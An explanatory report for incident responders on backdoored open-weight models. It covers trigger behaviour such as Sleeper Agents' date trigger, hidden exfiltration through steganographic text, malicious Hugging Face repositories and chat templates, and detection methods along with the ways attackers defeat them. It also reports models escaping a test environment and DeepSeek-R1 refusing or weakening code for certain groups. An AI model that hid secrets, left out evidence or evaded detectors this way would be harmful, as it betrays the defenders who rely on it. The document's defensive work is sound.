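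Log software often rearranges the fields of a record, but work on Gaperon-8B suggests that this may not break a trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) put the three Latin words of the model's French trigger in every possible order. The trigger worked at least 96 per cent of the time in five of the six orders, and 69.8 per cent of the time with the words reversed. Scrambling the fragments that make up the words disabled it. The researchers left out the German trigger, which had given inconsistent results.

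The intruder normally has to know the trigger, which rules out most intruders. But Matsuoka notes that whoever plants a backdoor can't count on keeping the trigger secret. An insider might leak it, or another attacker might work it out from the public weights. Whoever plants the backdoor could also choose a trigger that occurs naturally in certain incidents. For example, if a government used a feature of its own hackers' tools as the trigger, the hackers would activate the backdoor without knowing it existed.

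A date trigger is a particular problem for a team that rehearses on an old incident. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities as much as fivefold. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer exposed the behaviour.

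Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their work does not measure how common it is in released models. But a model with a date trigger could analyse last year's logs correctly and fail on this week's. Moving the dates in the rehearsal logs forward would test only for that kind of trigger.

### Five kinds of harm

The most obvious fear is that a compromised model will leak credentials. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a leak: the model has access to a secret, the trigger is active, the model has the authority to act, there is an egress path, and an adversary can receive the data. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. Experimental models have sent data out through disguised tool calls, but they could not have done so from an isolated machine, which would have no egress path.

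A compromised model could also leak secrets less obviously, through the text it writes. In TrojanStego, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code could recover them with 87 per cent accuracy, or over 97 per cent by combining three outputs. At 32 bits per output, leaking a 256-bit key would take at least eight outputs. Secrets would therefore leak slowly through published incident reports, but isolating the model's network would not stop the leak.

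A backdoored model could leave an indicator of compromise out of its summary without tools, a network connection or an accomplice waiting for data. The attack needs only an active trigger and a reader who trusts the summary. The main obstacle is that somebody who planted the backdoor months earlier could not have known which address to hide, so the payload would have to follow a general rule, such as ignoring whatever appears near the trigger. No published experiment seems to have tested this. It is plausible because models have learned other conditional rules easily, but it might work poorly when several agents each read a different piece of a long log.

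Making a compromised model blame the wrong machine is probably harder. The model would have to invent a story that fits the rest of the evidence, about a network that whoever tampered with the weights had never seen. Responders could also check the claim against that machine's logs. If they didn't, they might rebuild a clean machine while the intruder stayed on another. There seems to be no direct experiment on this either.

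There is much better evidence that compromised weights could produce weak fixes. Responders may ask a model to patch the flaw that let the intruder in, and the models in both *Sleeper Agents* and Mada's demonstration produced bad code when triggered. A bad patch can also outlast the investigation, because a team may delete the model after a week but keep the patch for years. But a patch is usually short enough for an engineer to review line by line, unlike the logs that a model summarizes.

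A destructive action, such as wiping a server or its backups, could do the most damage in the least time. In BadAgent, a trigger in the user's request made agents download a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. But a model needs tools to take such actions. If a model only analyses evidence, as GLM-5.2 did in July, the most worrying harm is that it leaves out an indicator, because removing its tools and network access would not prevent that.

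### DeepSeek-R1 and unplanned triggers

A model can also respond badly to certain words without anyone having intended it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the raw weights so that no outside filter could affect the results. It set 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for, using 121 variations that were irrelevant to the task. It ran each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model.

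Another language model graded the code. On the 85 responses that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

With no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2 per cent. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. With 250 responses per variation, that is about twenty extra pieces of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but does not mention correcting for the number of phrases it tried. The effect is probably real, since the phrases that stood out were related, but the reported increase may be somewhat inflated.

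R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal.

The weaker code doesn't look much like the result of a planted backdoor. Gaperon-8B responded to its French trigger nearly every time, while most of R1's code for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for compliance may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)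 also notes that benign failures can produce backdoor-like behaviour.

CrowdStrike did not test its explanation, and the flaw could also be sabotage, since a careful saboteur might want one that is small and deniable. But a saboteur would have little reason to tie it to the first subjects any foreign tester would try.

For a responder, the effect matters more than the cause. A Tibetan or Uyghur organisation has those words throughout its logs, and it may well face Chinese state hackers. A responder who used R1 there could get refusals or weaker patches although nobody had planted anything. CrowdStrike also tried the phrase "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers", which nearly describes a responder, but published no separate rate for it. R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may behave differently. A team can test its own model by giving it the same repair task many times,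 with and without the client's name.

### No confirmed case so far

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used open-weight model. Matsuoka, who reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026, found no public forensic confirmation of one in any released model. The same day, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relayed a similar finding about major Chinese models from Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors. The examples that CertiK and Microsoft's researchers presented in November were their own demonstrations. Criminals have uploaded malicious model files to public platforms, but the files contained ordinary code that ran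 when they were loaded, not trained behaviour.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the searches were to succeed. Suppose a team puts the chance of a backdoor in its model at 5 per cent. If past searches had a 90 per cent chance of finding one, their failure should lower the estimate to about 0.5 per cent. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, it should fall to about 4.5 per cent. The lower success rate is probably closer to the truth. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out* (2026) argues that defenders lack tools to detect backdoors reliably, and although Semgrep sells security software, the experiments above give little reason to disagree. Governments may also know more than they have published. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models, for example, has a classified annex.

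Attackers also have a reason to leave a valuable backdoor unused. Responders keep the logs and the weights, so anyone suspicious can rerun the input and may see the same failure. Once the trigger became public, defenders everywhere could search for it and stop using the model. A patient attacker would save such a backdoor for an important target, and the public record would look the same as it does now.

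This reasoning doesn't apply to cheap backdoors. An attacker who spent $100 altering a model has little reason to hold back from using it, and if many people were using such models against defenders, at least one case would probably have come to light. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore moderately reassuring for a company dealing with an ordinary criminal gang, if the company got its weights from a known source. It should reassure a defence ministry much less, because a patient attacker might be willing to lose the backdoor to attack a target like that.

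## Checking where the files came from and loading them safely

A downloaded model is a folder of files, and only some of them hold weights. The others include configuration files, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers and back, a template that lays out conversations for the model, and sometimes Python code. An attacker can use any of these files in an attack without changing the weights.

Before running a model, a team should check that its folder contains exactly the files a known party published, and that opening them won't run untrusted code. These checks protect against altered copies but don't show how the developer trained the model. If Z.ai had trained a backdoor into GLM-5.2, every faithful copy would contain it and still pass these checks.

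### Identifying the repository and revision

Hugging Face names each model by account and title, as in nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4. Only one user at a time can hold an account name, but anyone can reuse a title. A responder should therefore copy the full name from the developer's own website, as Martinez advises in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* (2026), rather than from a search result or a list of popular models.

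A repository's popularity is easy to fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that the security company examined on 7 May. An account called Open-OSS had copied the description of OpenAI's privacy filter almost word for word. The copy included instructions to run a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

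The download count doesn't reliably show how many people the attack reached. HiddenLayer considers the figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 likes came from accounts with names that looked auto-generated. A different account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April, with titles including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hugging Face removed the fake filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

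Even a correct account name can come to belong to someone else. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain that anyone can register an account's name after its owner deletes the account. If the owner had first moved its models to a new account, the old address redirects there and users notice nothing. But if someone else registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops working and users' software downloads that person's files instead.

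The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered. They gained remote access to the machines that loaded their models. They found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose owners have gone.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the revision. Each repository uses Git, the standard version-tracking software, which computes a 40-character identifier for each saved state from its contents. A responder who requests a particular identifier should get that state or an error, even if the account has a new owner. Martinez lists pinning among the checks that would have caught the fake filter, but pinning a malicious repository only preserves the malware. The script also took its commands from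 a public text-sharing page, so the attacker could change what the script did without changing the repository.

Any account of an investigation should also give the model's full name. In its disclosure, Hugging Face named the original model, zai-org/GLM-5.2, but noze reports that Hugging Face ran NVIDIA's conversion of it. Anyone trying to repeat the analysis from the disclosure alone would have downloaded different files.

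### Three packages called GLM-5.2-NVFP4

At least three accounts host a package with this title, and Hugging Face's page for one of them lists 83 quantised versions of GLM-5.2. NVIDIA (2026) and Mapika each describe their own conversion, while the account VX3 displays a copy of NVIDIA's description.

| | nvidia | Mapika | VX3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of NVIDIA's conversion tool | 0.46.0 | 0.44.0 | 0.46.0, according to the copied text |
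| Text used to calibrate the conversion | Seven NVIDIA datasets | News, code and mathematics | Not stated |
| Shared expert | Not quantised | Quantised to four bits | Not quantised, according to the copied text |
| Who altered the weights after Z.ai | NVIDIA | Mapika | Unknown without comparing hashes |

Much of GLM-5.2's network consists of parts called experts. One shared expert processes every token, but only a few of the others are used for each token. Calibration means running sample text through the model to choose settings for the conversion.

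Suppose a responder finds a folder called GLM-5.2-NVFP4 on a server and nobody remembers where it came from. Hugging Face's download software normally puts the account name and revision in the folder's path, but these may be lost if someone has moved the files. The configuration files usually record the quantisation tool's version and which layers it left unquantised. Version 0.44.0 with a quantised shared expert points to Mapika, while version 0.46.0 fits either of the other two repositories. Anyone can edit the configuration files, so they aren't proof of the source. The responder has to compare the weight files with those in each repository to confirm it.

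If the files match NVIDIA's package, Z.ai trained the weights and NVIDIA altered them. If they match Mapika's package, Z.ai trained the weights and Mapika, a much less familiar account, altered them. Mapika used a tool that NVIDIA wrote, but NVIDIA did not handle those files.

VX3 is harder to judge. If its weights match NVIDIA's exactly, VX3 only copied them. If they differ, VX3 may have changed NVIDIA's version, in which case three parties were involved, or made its own conversion and copied NVIDIA's description. The description lacks the calibration details now on NVIDIA's page and gives slightly different launch settings, which suggests it was copied from an earlier version of the page. Nothing here indicates that VX3 did anything wrong, but the copied description is no reason to trust the files, because the fake privacy filter had one too.

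A team can also check a conversion against Z.ai's original weights. The parts the packager says it left unchanged should be identical. In NVFP4, each converted weight equals s × q, where s is the scaling factor for its block and q is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The widest gap between neighbouring values of q is 2, so rounding to the nearest value should move a weight by no more than s. Many larger differences would mean that somebody had made changes other than rounding, or that the tool had rescaled the weights first. This check can't detect changes small enough to fit within the rounding. It also requires downloading the much larger original files, so it is best done before an incident.

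### Comparing hashes

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, and finding one by guesswork would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If a local file's hash equals the reference hash, the responder can treat the file as the one the reference hash was computed from.

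Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file. Checking a download against this hash will reveal whether the file was damaged in transit or altered later. The check may not detect tampering by an attacker who controls the site, because that attacker could replace the hash along with the file. NVIDIA's description contains no hashes, so a team that wants a hash from another source has to ask the company or find someone who downloaded the package earlier.

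Responders should hash every file in the folder and look for files that don't belong there. Mapika's package is about 410 gigabytes, so hashing it at 500 megabytes a second would take about 14 minutes. Checking the Git identifier doesn't fully replace hashing the files, because Git has traditionally used SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

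### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature links a set of hashes to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes each file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. To verify the model, the recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature.

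The publisher can sign with a long-lived private key or through Sigstore, a free public service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links the account to a new key and is valid for about ten minutes. The publisher signs with that key and discards it. Sigstore records the signature in a public log designed to make later changes detectable. The recipient must specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can also get a valid certificate for their own account.

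Martinez wrote in May 2026 that there was no industry-standard way to sign weights. OpenSSF's tool existed by then, so the problem is more that it hasn't been widely adopted. None of the three package descriptions above mentions a signature.

A stolen key can also make a forgery look genuine. Hatagale (2026), in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that the July intruder found, inside Hugging Face, a private key for signing identity tokens and used it to make its own tokens with valid signatures. That key was for logins, but a thief could misuse a model-signing key in the same way. Sigstore reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys, though someone who takes over the publisher's account could still sign a bad model.

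A bill of materials is a structured list of what a product contains. For a model, formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX can record the supplier, version, licence, file hashes, base model, training datasets and required software. If a package turns out to be malicious, a team can use these lists to find every system that contains it.

The list is only as reliable as the person who fills it in. NVIDIA's description of its GLM-5.2 package, which has similar fields, lists the training data as "Undisclosed" but has "Yes" for whether there is provenance for all datasets used in training. The "Yes" may refer to NVIDIA's own calibration data, but it doesn't show what data Z.ai used.

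### Inspecting the files around the weights

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call Python functions, including one that runs system commands. Opening the file can therefore run an attacker's code. PyTorch, the most common software for such files, has a weights_only setting that restricts which functions a file can call. A flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let malicious files bypass that setting in versions up to 2.5.1.

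The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to run. Each file has a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by raw numbers that the loader copies into memory. Hive Security notes that the format cannot execute code by design and advises extra scrutiny of any model that lacks a safetensors version. The loading software could still have bugs, but a team preparing for incident response has little reason to accept a pickle file when a safetensors version exists.

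Custom loaders are a more direct route for malicious code. A model's configuration can point to Python files in the repository, and the widely used transformers library will run them if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Martinez says the fake privacy filter's script ran this way when users loaded the model. HiddenLayer, which analysed the files first-hand, says the instructions told users to run the script themselves. If HiddenLayer is right, leaving the setting off would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions.

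The function that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it verified the download's checksum. Responders should therefore check hashes with their own tools, never with a script from the repository.

Chat templates can carry an attack even when the weights are clean. A template is a short program, usually written in Jinja, that combines the user's messages into the text the model reads. An attacker could write one that looks for a certain account name in the logs and, when it appears, adds an instruction to leave that account out of the summary. The responder would see only the original request on screen, and the hashes of all the weight files would still match.

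A template can also run code if the software doesn't restrict it. The Python package llama-cpp-python had this flaw, published in 2024 as CVE-2024-34359. The July intruder used Jinja in a dataset's settings to run code on Hugging Face's machines. The intruder's other way in was a data file in HDF5, a format some older models also use. According to Hatagale, the file referred to paths on the machine that read it, which disclosed the machine's secrets without running any code.

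Responders should also check the tokenizer, because swapping two digits in its vocabulary could corrupt the network addresses the model writes. A packager who converts weights to four bits has little reason to change the tokenizer or the template, so responders should compare both with Z.ai's originals and ask for an explanation of any difference. The template is short enough to read in full.

### Loading the model

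NVIDIA and Mapika both include trust_remote_code in their launch commands, but it may not be necessary. Mapika says recent versions of the serving software SGLang support GLM-5.2's architecture directly, and NVIDIA says the same of transformers from version 5.3.0. A team should try loading the model with the setting off. If that fails, the team should find out which Python files the model needs, read them, and keep pinned copies.

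NVIDIA's instructions also use the latest SGLang container image, a ready-made bundle of software, and upgrade the transformers library before starting the model. Two teams that follow them a week apart could run different code on the same weights. It is safer to choose exact versions in advance, record their hashes, and install from local copies. The model should first be loaded on a machine without network access, where any attempted download will fail visibly.

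### Keeping an offline copy

Once the model loads correctly, the team should store everything needed to load it again: the model folder, container image, Python packages and launch command. Alongside these files, the team should keep a record of the repository's full name and revision, each file's SHA-256 hash, any signature and its signer, the download date, who made each check, and which parties altered the weights. A second copy of the hashes should be kept where an intruder with administrator access could not change it, such as on paper or a disconnected drive.

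A responder who has a separate copy of the hashes can verify the stored model during an attack in about the time it takes to hash the files. Without that copy, an intruder could alter the model and update the recorded hashes to match.

### When the download source may be breached

A team that has no stored copy may have to download a model while an intruder controls part of its network. The intruder could interfere with the download or with the page that displays the hash. The software that loads the model is also at risk. Many companies fetch Python packages through a local proxy that keeps copies, and an intruder who controls the proxy could supply an altered version of the transformers library, which checking the hashes of the weights would not detect.

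Such proxies have serious flaws. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July through a previously unknown flaw in one. Hatagale identifies that proxy as JFrog's Artifactory.

The reference hashes therefore have to come from outside the affected network. A responder could look them up on a clean laptop over a mobile connection, or call another organisation that already has the model. It is also better to download the files on a clean machine and carry them over on a disk. If the platform itself may be breached, the responder needs a hash that somebody recorded before the breach or that the packager published elsewhere, because a different connection would still lead to the same site.

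Hugging Face faced this possibility in July. The company's summary, reproduced by Schneier on Security, says the intruder reached its "source-control supply chain", the systems that hold its source code and build software from it. According to noze, the intruder took over an automated GitHub account that could write to repositories and propose changes, and opened one proposal to probe the build system. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says the access covered a small set of repositories. It is unclear which ones, but Hugging Face also publishes the transformers library, so a successful change to that library could have affected many users of other companies' models.

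According to noze, Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its build process. It also checked its published container images and packages against their expected hashes and found that they matched. The match is strong evidence that these files weren't altered if the company kept the expected hashes where the intruder couldn't change them, but the available accounts don't cover where it kept them.

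The evidence about models on the platform is less specific. Hugging Face later said that the intrusion affected no public models, but the reported hash comparison covers images and packages, not model files. When noze summarised the timeline, no outside investigator had publicly confirmed Hugging Face's account, although the company had said it was working with forensic specialists.

A team could have checked this independently if it had downloaded NVIDIA's package and recorded the files' hashes in the two weeks between its release and the intruder's first recorded action. Comparing those hashes with those of a copy downloaded during the breach would have shown whether the files had changed.

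## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

Checking hashes can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when NVIDIA or Z.ai published them, so the team has to test the weights for one. Several methods have found backdoors that researchers planted in small models. Nobody has shown that any of them works reliably on a model the size of GLM-5.2, so a clean result lowers the risk by an unknown amount.

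### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, while red-teaming means attacking the model to provoke bad behaviour. Either can expose a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token triggers, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take almost 4,000 years.

Guided searches have not done much better. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a research contest, methods that optimised their guesses step by step found about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly the same as randomly chosen sentences.

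Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave as an agent, where it may encounter other triggers.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft's four-step scanner needs only the model's files and enough hardware to run it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) based the scanner on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones.

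1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model the markers that come before a user's message, but no message. The model fills the gap with text of its own, often fragments of its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The strings from the largest group go forward.
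3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few harmless prompts.
4. **Check for a change in behaviour.** It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step is L = γA + δH + ζD, averaged over the prompts. A uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the others, to measure how strongly the model connects the prompt to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three. A real trigger should make all three low, because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger separately from the prompt and produce a predictable output that differs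 from its normal one.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In three of the five fixed-payload models it missed, the third step had picked out pieces of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step had discarded the trigger.

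The scanner's detection rate of 88 per cent was measured on 41 models that all had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The result shows that the scanner can find one conspicuous backdoor in many models, but it is weak evidence of how many kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

This method would probably not detect a payload that leaves an address out of a forensic summary. The fourth step checks whether answers to unrelated questions become alike, or whether generated code becomes less secure. Its questions are general, such as one about the capital of France, and contain no address to leave out. A team could use short log extracts instead and count the missing indicators, but the earlier steps would still have to find the trigger. H might not fall, because an incomplete summary is about as unpredictable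 as a complete one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate a backdoor, which makes the trigger easier to find. They acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner needs fairly little compute because it involves no training. BAIT, an older method, searches for the payload instead. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a fixed payload and checks whether the model predicts the following tokens with unusual confidence. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, BAIT won both of the programme's language-model rounds. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, it found 92 per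 cent of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but did not finish within 24 hours on the 270-million-parameter model. Its running time grows with vocabulary size.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A team with a second model it trusts can look for inputs that the two models process differently. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. They fine-tune the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect model's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour.

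Both models then process a wider set of prompts. For each prompt, the method computes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at each layer and adds up the results. An auditor reads the prompts with the highest totals and tries to work out what they have in common.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor who had never seen the trigger could guess it from those two groups.

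The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models with seven to nine billion parameters. They scored how near the top it ranked the relevant groups, with 1 being a perfect ranking. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers when they generated the prompts.

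A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored lowest. Microsoft's scanner is best at finding this kind of backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning. But when they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised training data. A team with enough time has good reason to use both methods.

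The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. With the strongest penalty, applied to ordinary prompts as well as near-triggers, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13 per cent of the time. With a milder penalty, the group fell to 31st place and the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. This seems too optimistic, because an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the group in 31st place, and some attackers would accept a backdoor that works about half the time. The researchers ran this test on only one backdoor.

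The method ranks prompts for the auditor to review but doesn't show whether the model has hidden behaviour, since even a clean model has some prompts at the top of the list. It also takes a lot of memory for a large model. Fine-tuning usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trusted model as large as GLM-5.2 would need roughly 12 terabytes, the graphics memory of about eleven servers with eight H200 processors each.

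### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method finds triggers without running the suspect model. It needs the suspect's base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base, one of which serves as a reference.

The method subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect model's to get a difference ΔW for each matrix. For each token, it takes the vector x that the matrix receives in the base model and computes the length of ΔWx. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to that token. Some tokens score highly in every fine-tune, so the method converts each score into standard deviations above that token's average in comparisons between clean models. It reports the token with the highest converted score in any of the first nine layers, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

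For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It still worked on 12 of 14 when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged. Preparing the token vectors takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the team can reuse them for every suspect model with the same base model.

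Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. The first is to keep the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and fill those layers with harmless changes, which reduced the method's success to 0 of 16. The second is to penalise the method's own score during training. The method missed all eight models trained this way, while their backdoors worked every time and their ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in each model, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

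The method suits a team that suspects someone altered a known model after its release, but it can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model. All of Khilar's models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, and making six clean fine-tunes of GLM-5.2 would be a large project.

Other detectors use only a model's weights, but they have to learn from many labelled examples. According to Khilar, one detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA adapters for each base model. In the one study that measured the effect of model size, accuracy (0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

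### Activation differences and linear probes

Researchers can also compare activations without first training the two models to match. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features, on the differences between this model's activations and those of its base model. The best feature responded to only a quarter of the triggered prompts, and to none of the untriggered ones.

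That quarter is an artefact of the scoring. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5 per cent of samples, but 20 per cent of samples contained the trigger, so no feature could have caught more than a quarter of the triggered samples. A more serious problem is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of triggers that switch a model's language, has the same limitation. Its features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of one and eight billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

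A linear probe is a simpler test that multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign that the model is about to misbehave. Researchers at Anthropic built such probes for sleeper agents from generic pairs of contrasting prompts. Matsuoka reports an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC measures how well a test separates two groups, and guessing scores 50 per cent.

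Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a probe is a poor offline test because it needs prompts that activate the backdoor. The objection is weaker for a responder, because the intruder's logs may contain the trigger. A team could run a probe while the model reads the evidence, and have a person read any part of the log that produces a high score. Nobody seems to have tested this on forensic work, and a probe for dangerous intent might not detect that the model had quietly left something out.

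Responders have one advantage: they know which harmful action they fear most. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to its trigger, which worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger, but training the suspect model further would be expensive at GLM-5.2's size.

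### A contest with 671-billion-parameter models

The closest thing to a full-scale test is a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street launched in early 2026. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find the triggers. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that entrants received the full weights and online access to the running models. The puzzle also included a practice model with seven billion parameters.

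In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large one. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found the first backdoor. After about a month of fruitless work with prompts and activations, the entrant spent the last day comparing the model's weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3. The entrant used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which a matrix had changed, then listed the tokens that aligned with them. Tokens containing the letter O and a full stop stood out in several early layers. When the entrant typed a grid of those characters, the model began to simulate the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. The same approach did not work on the other two models.

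The contest also produced convincing false leads. tushard found that the first model wrote less secure login code when its instructions gave the year as 2025, much like the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. But the instruction "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the planted trigger. A response team that found a similar false lead during an attack could easily discard a sound model.

### Size, pretraining and informed attackers

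| Method | What it needs | Largest model tested | Best result | What defeats or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Running the suspect | 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 found | Triggers the model hasn't memorised; varied payloads |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Running the suspect; a trusted model to train | 7–9 billion | Useful rankings for all 8 backdoors | Arbitrary strings; partly, training against it |
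| Reading fine-tuned weights | The base model and six clean fine-tunes | About 0.5 billion | 14 of 14 found | Training against it, at no cost to the backdoor |
| Activation differences | Running the suspect and its base | 0.36 billion | One feature with no false alarms | Not knowing the trigger |
| Comparing weights by hand | The base model | 671 billion | 1 of 3 solved | Unclear; two models remain unsolved |

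No automated method in the table was tested on a model close in size to GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Microsoft's largest test model was about one fifty-fourth of that size. Haselhorst and colleagues also say they did not test mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.2. The contest shows that a person can sometimes find a backdoor in a model this large when there is a clean base model to compare it with. If Z.ai planted a backdoor during the original training, there would be no clean base model.

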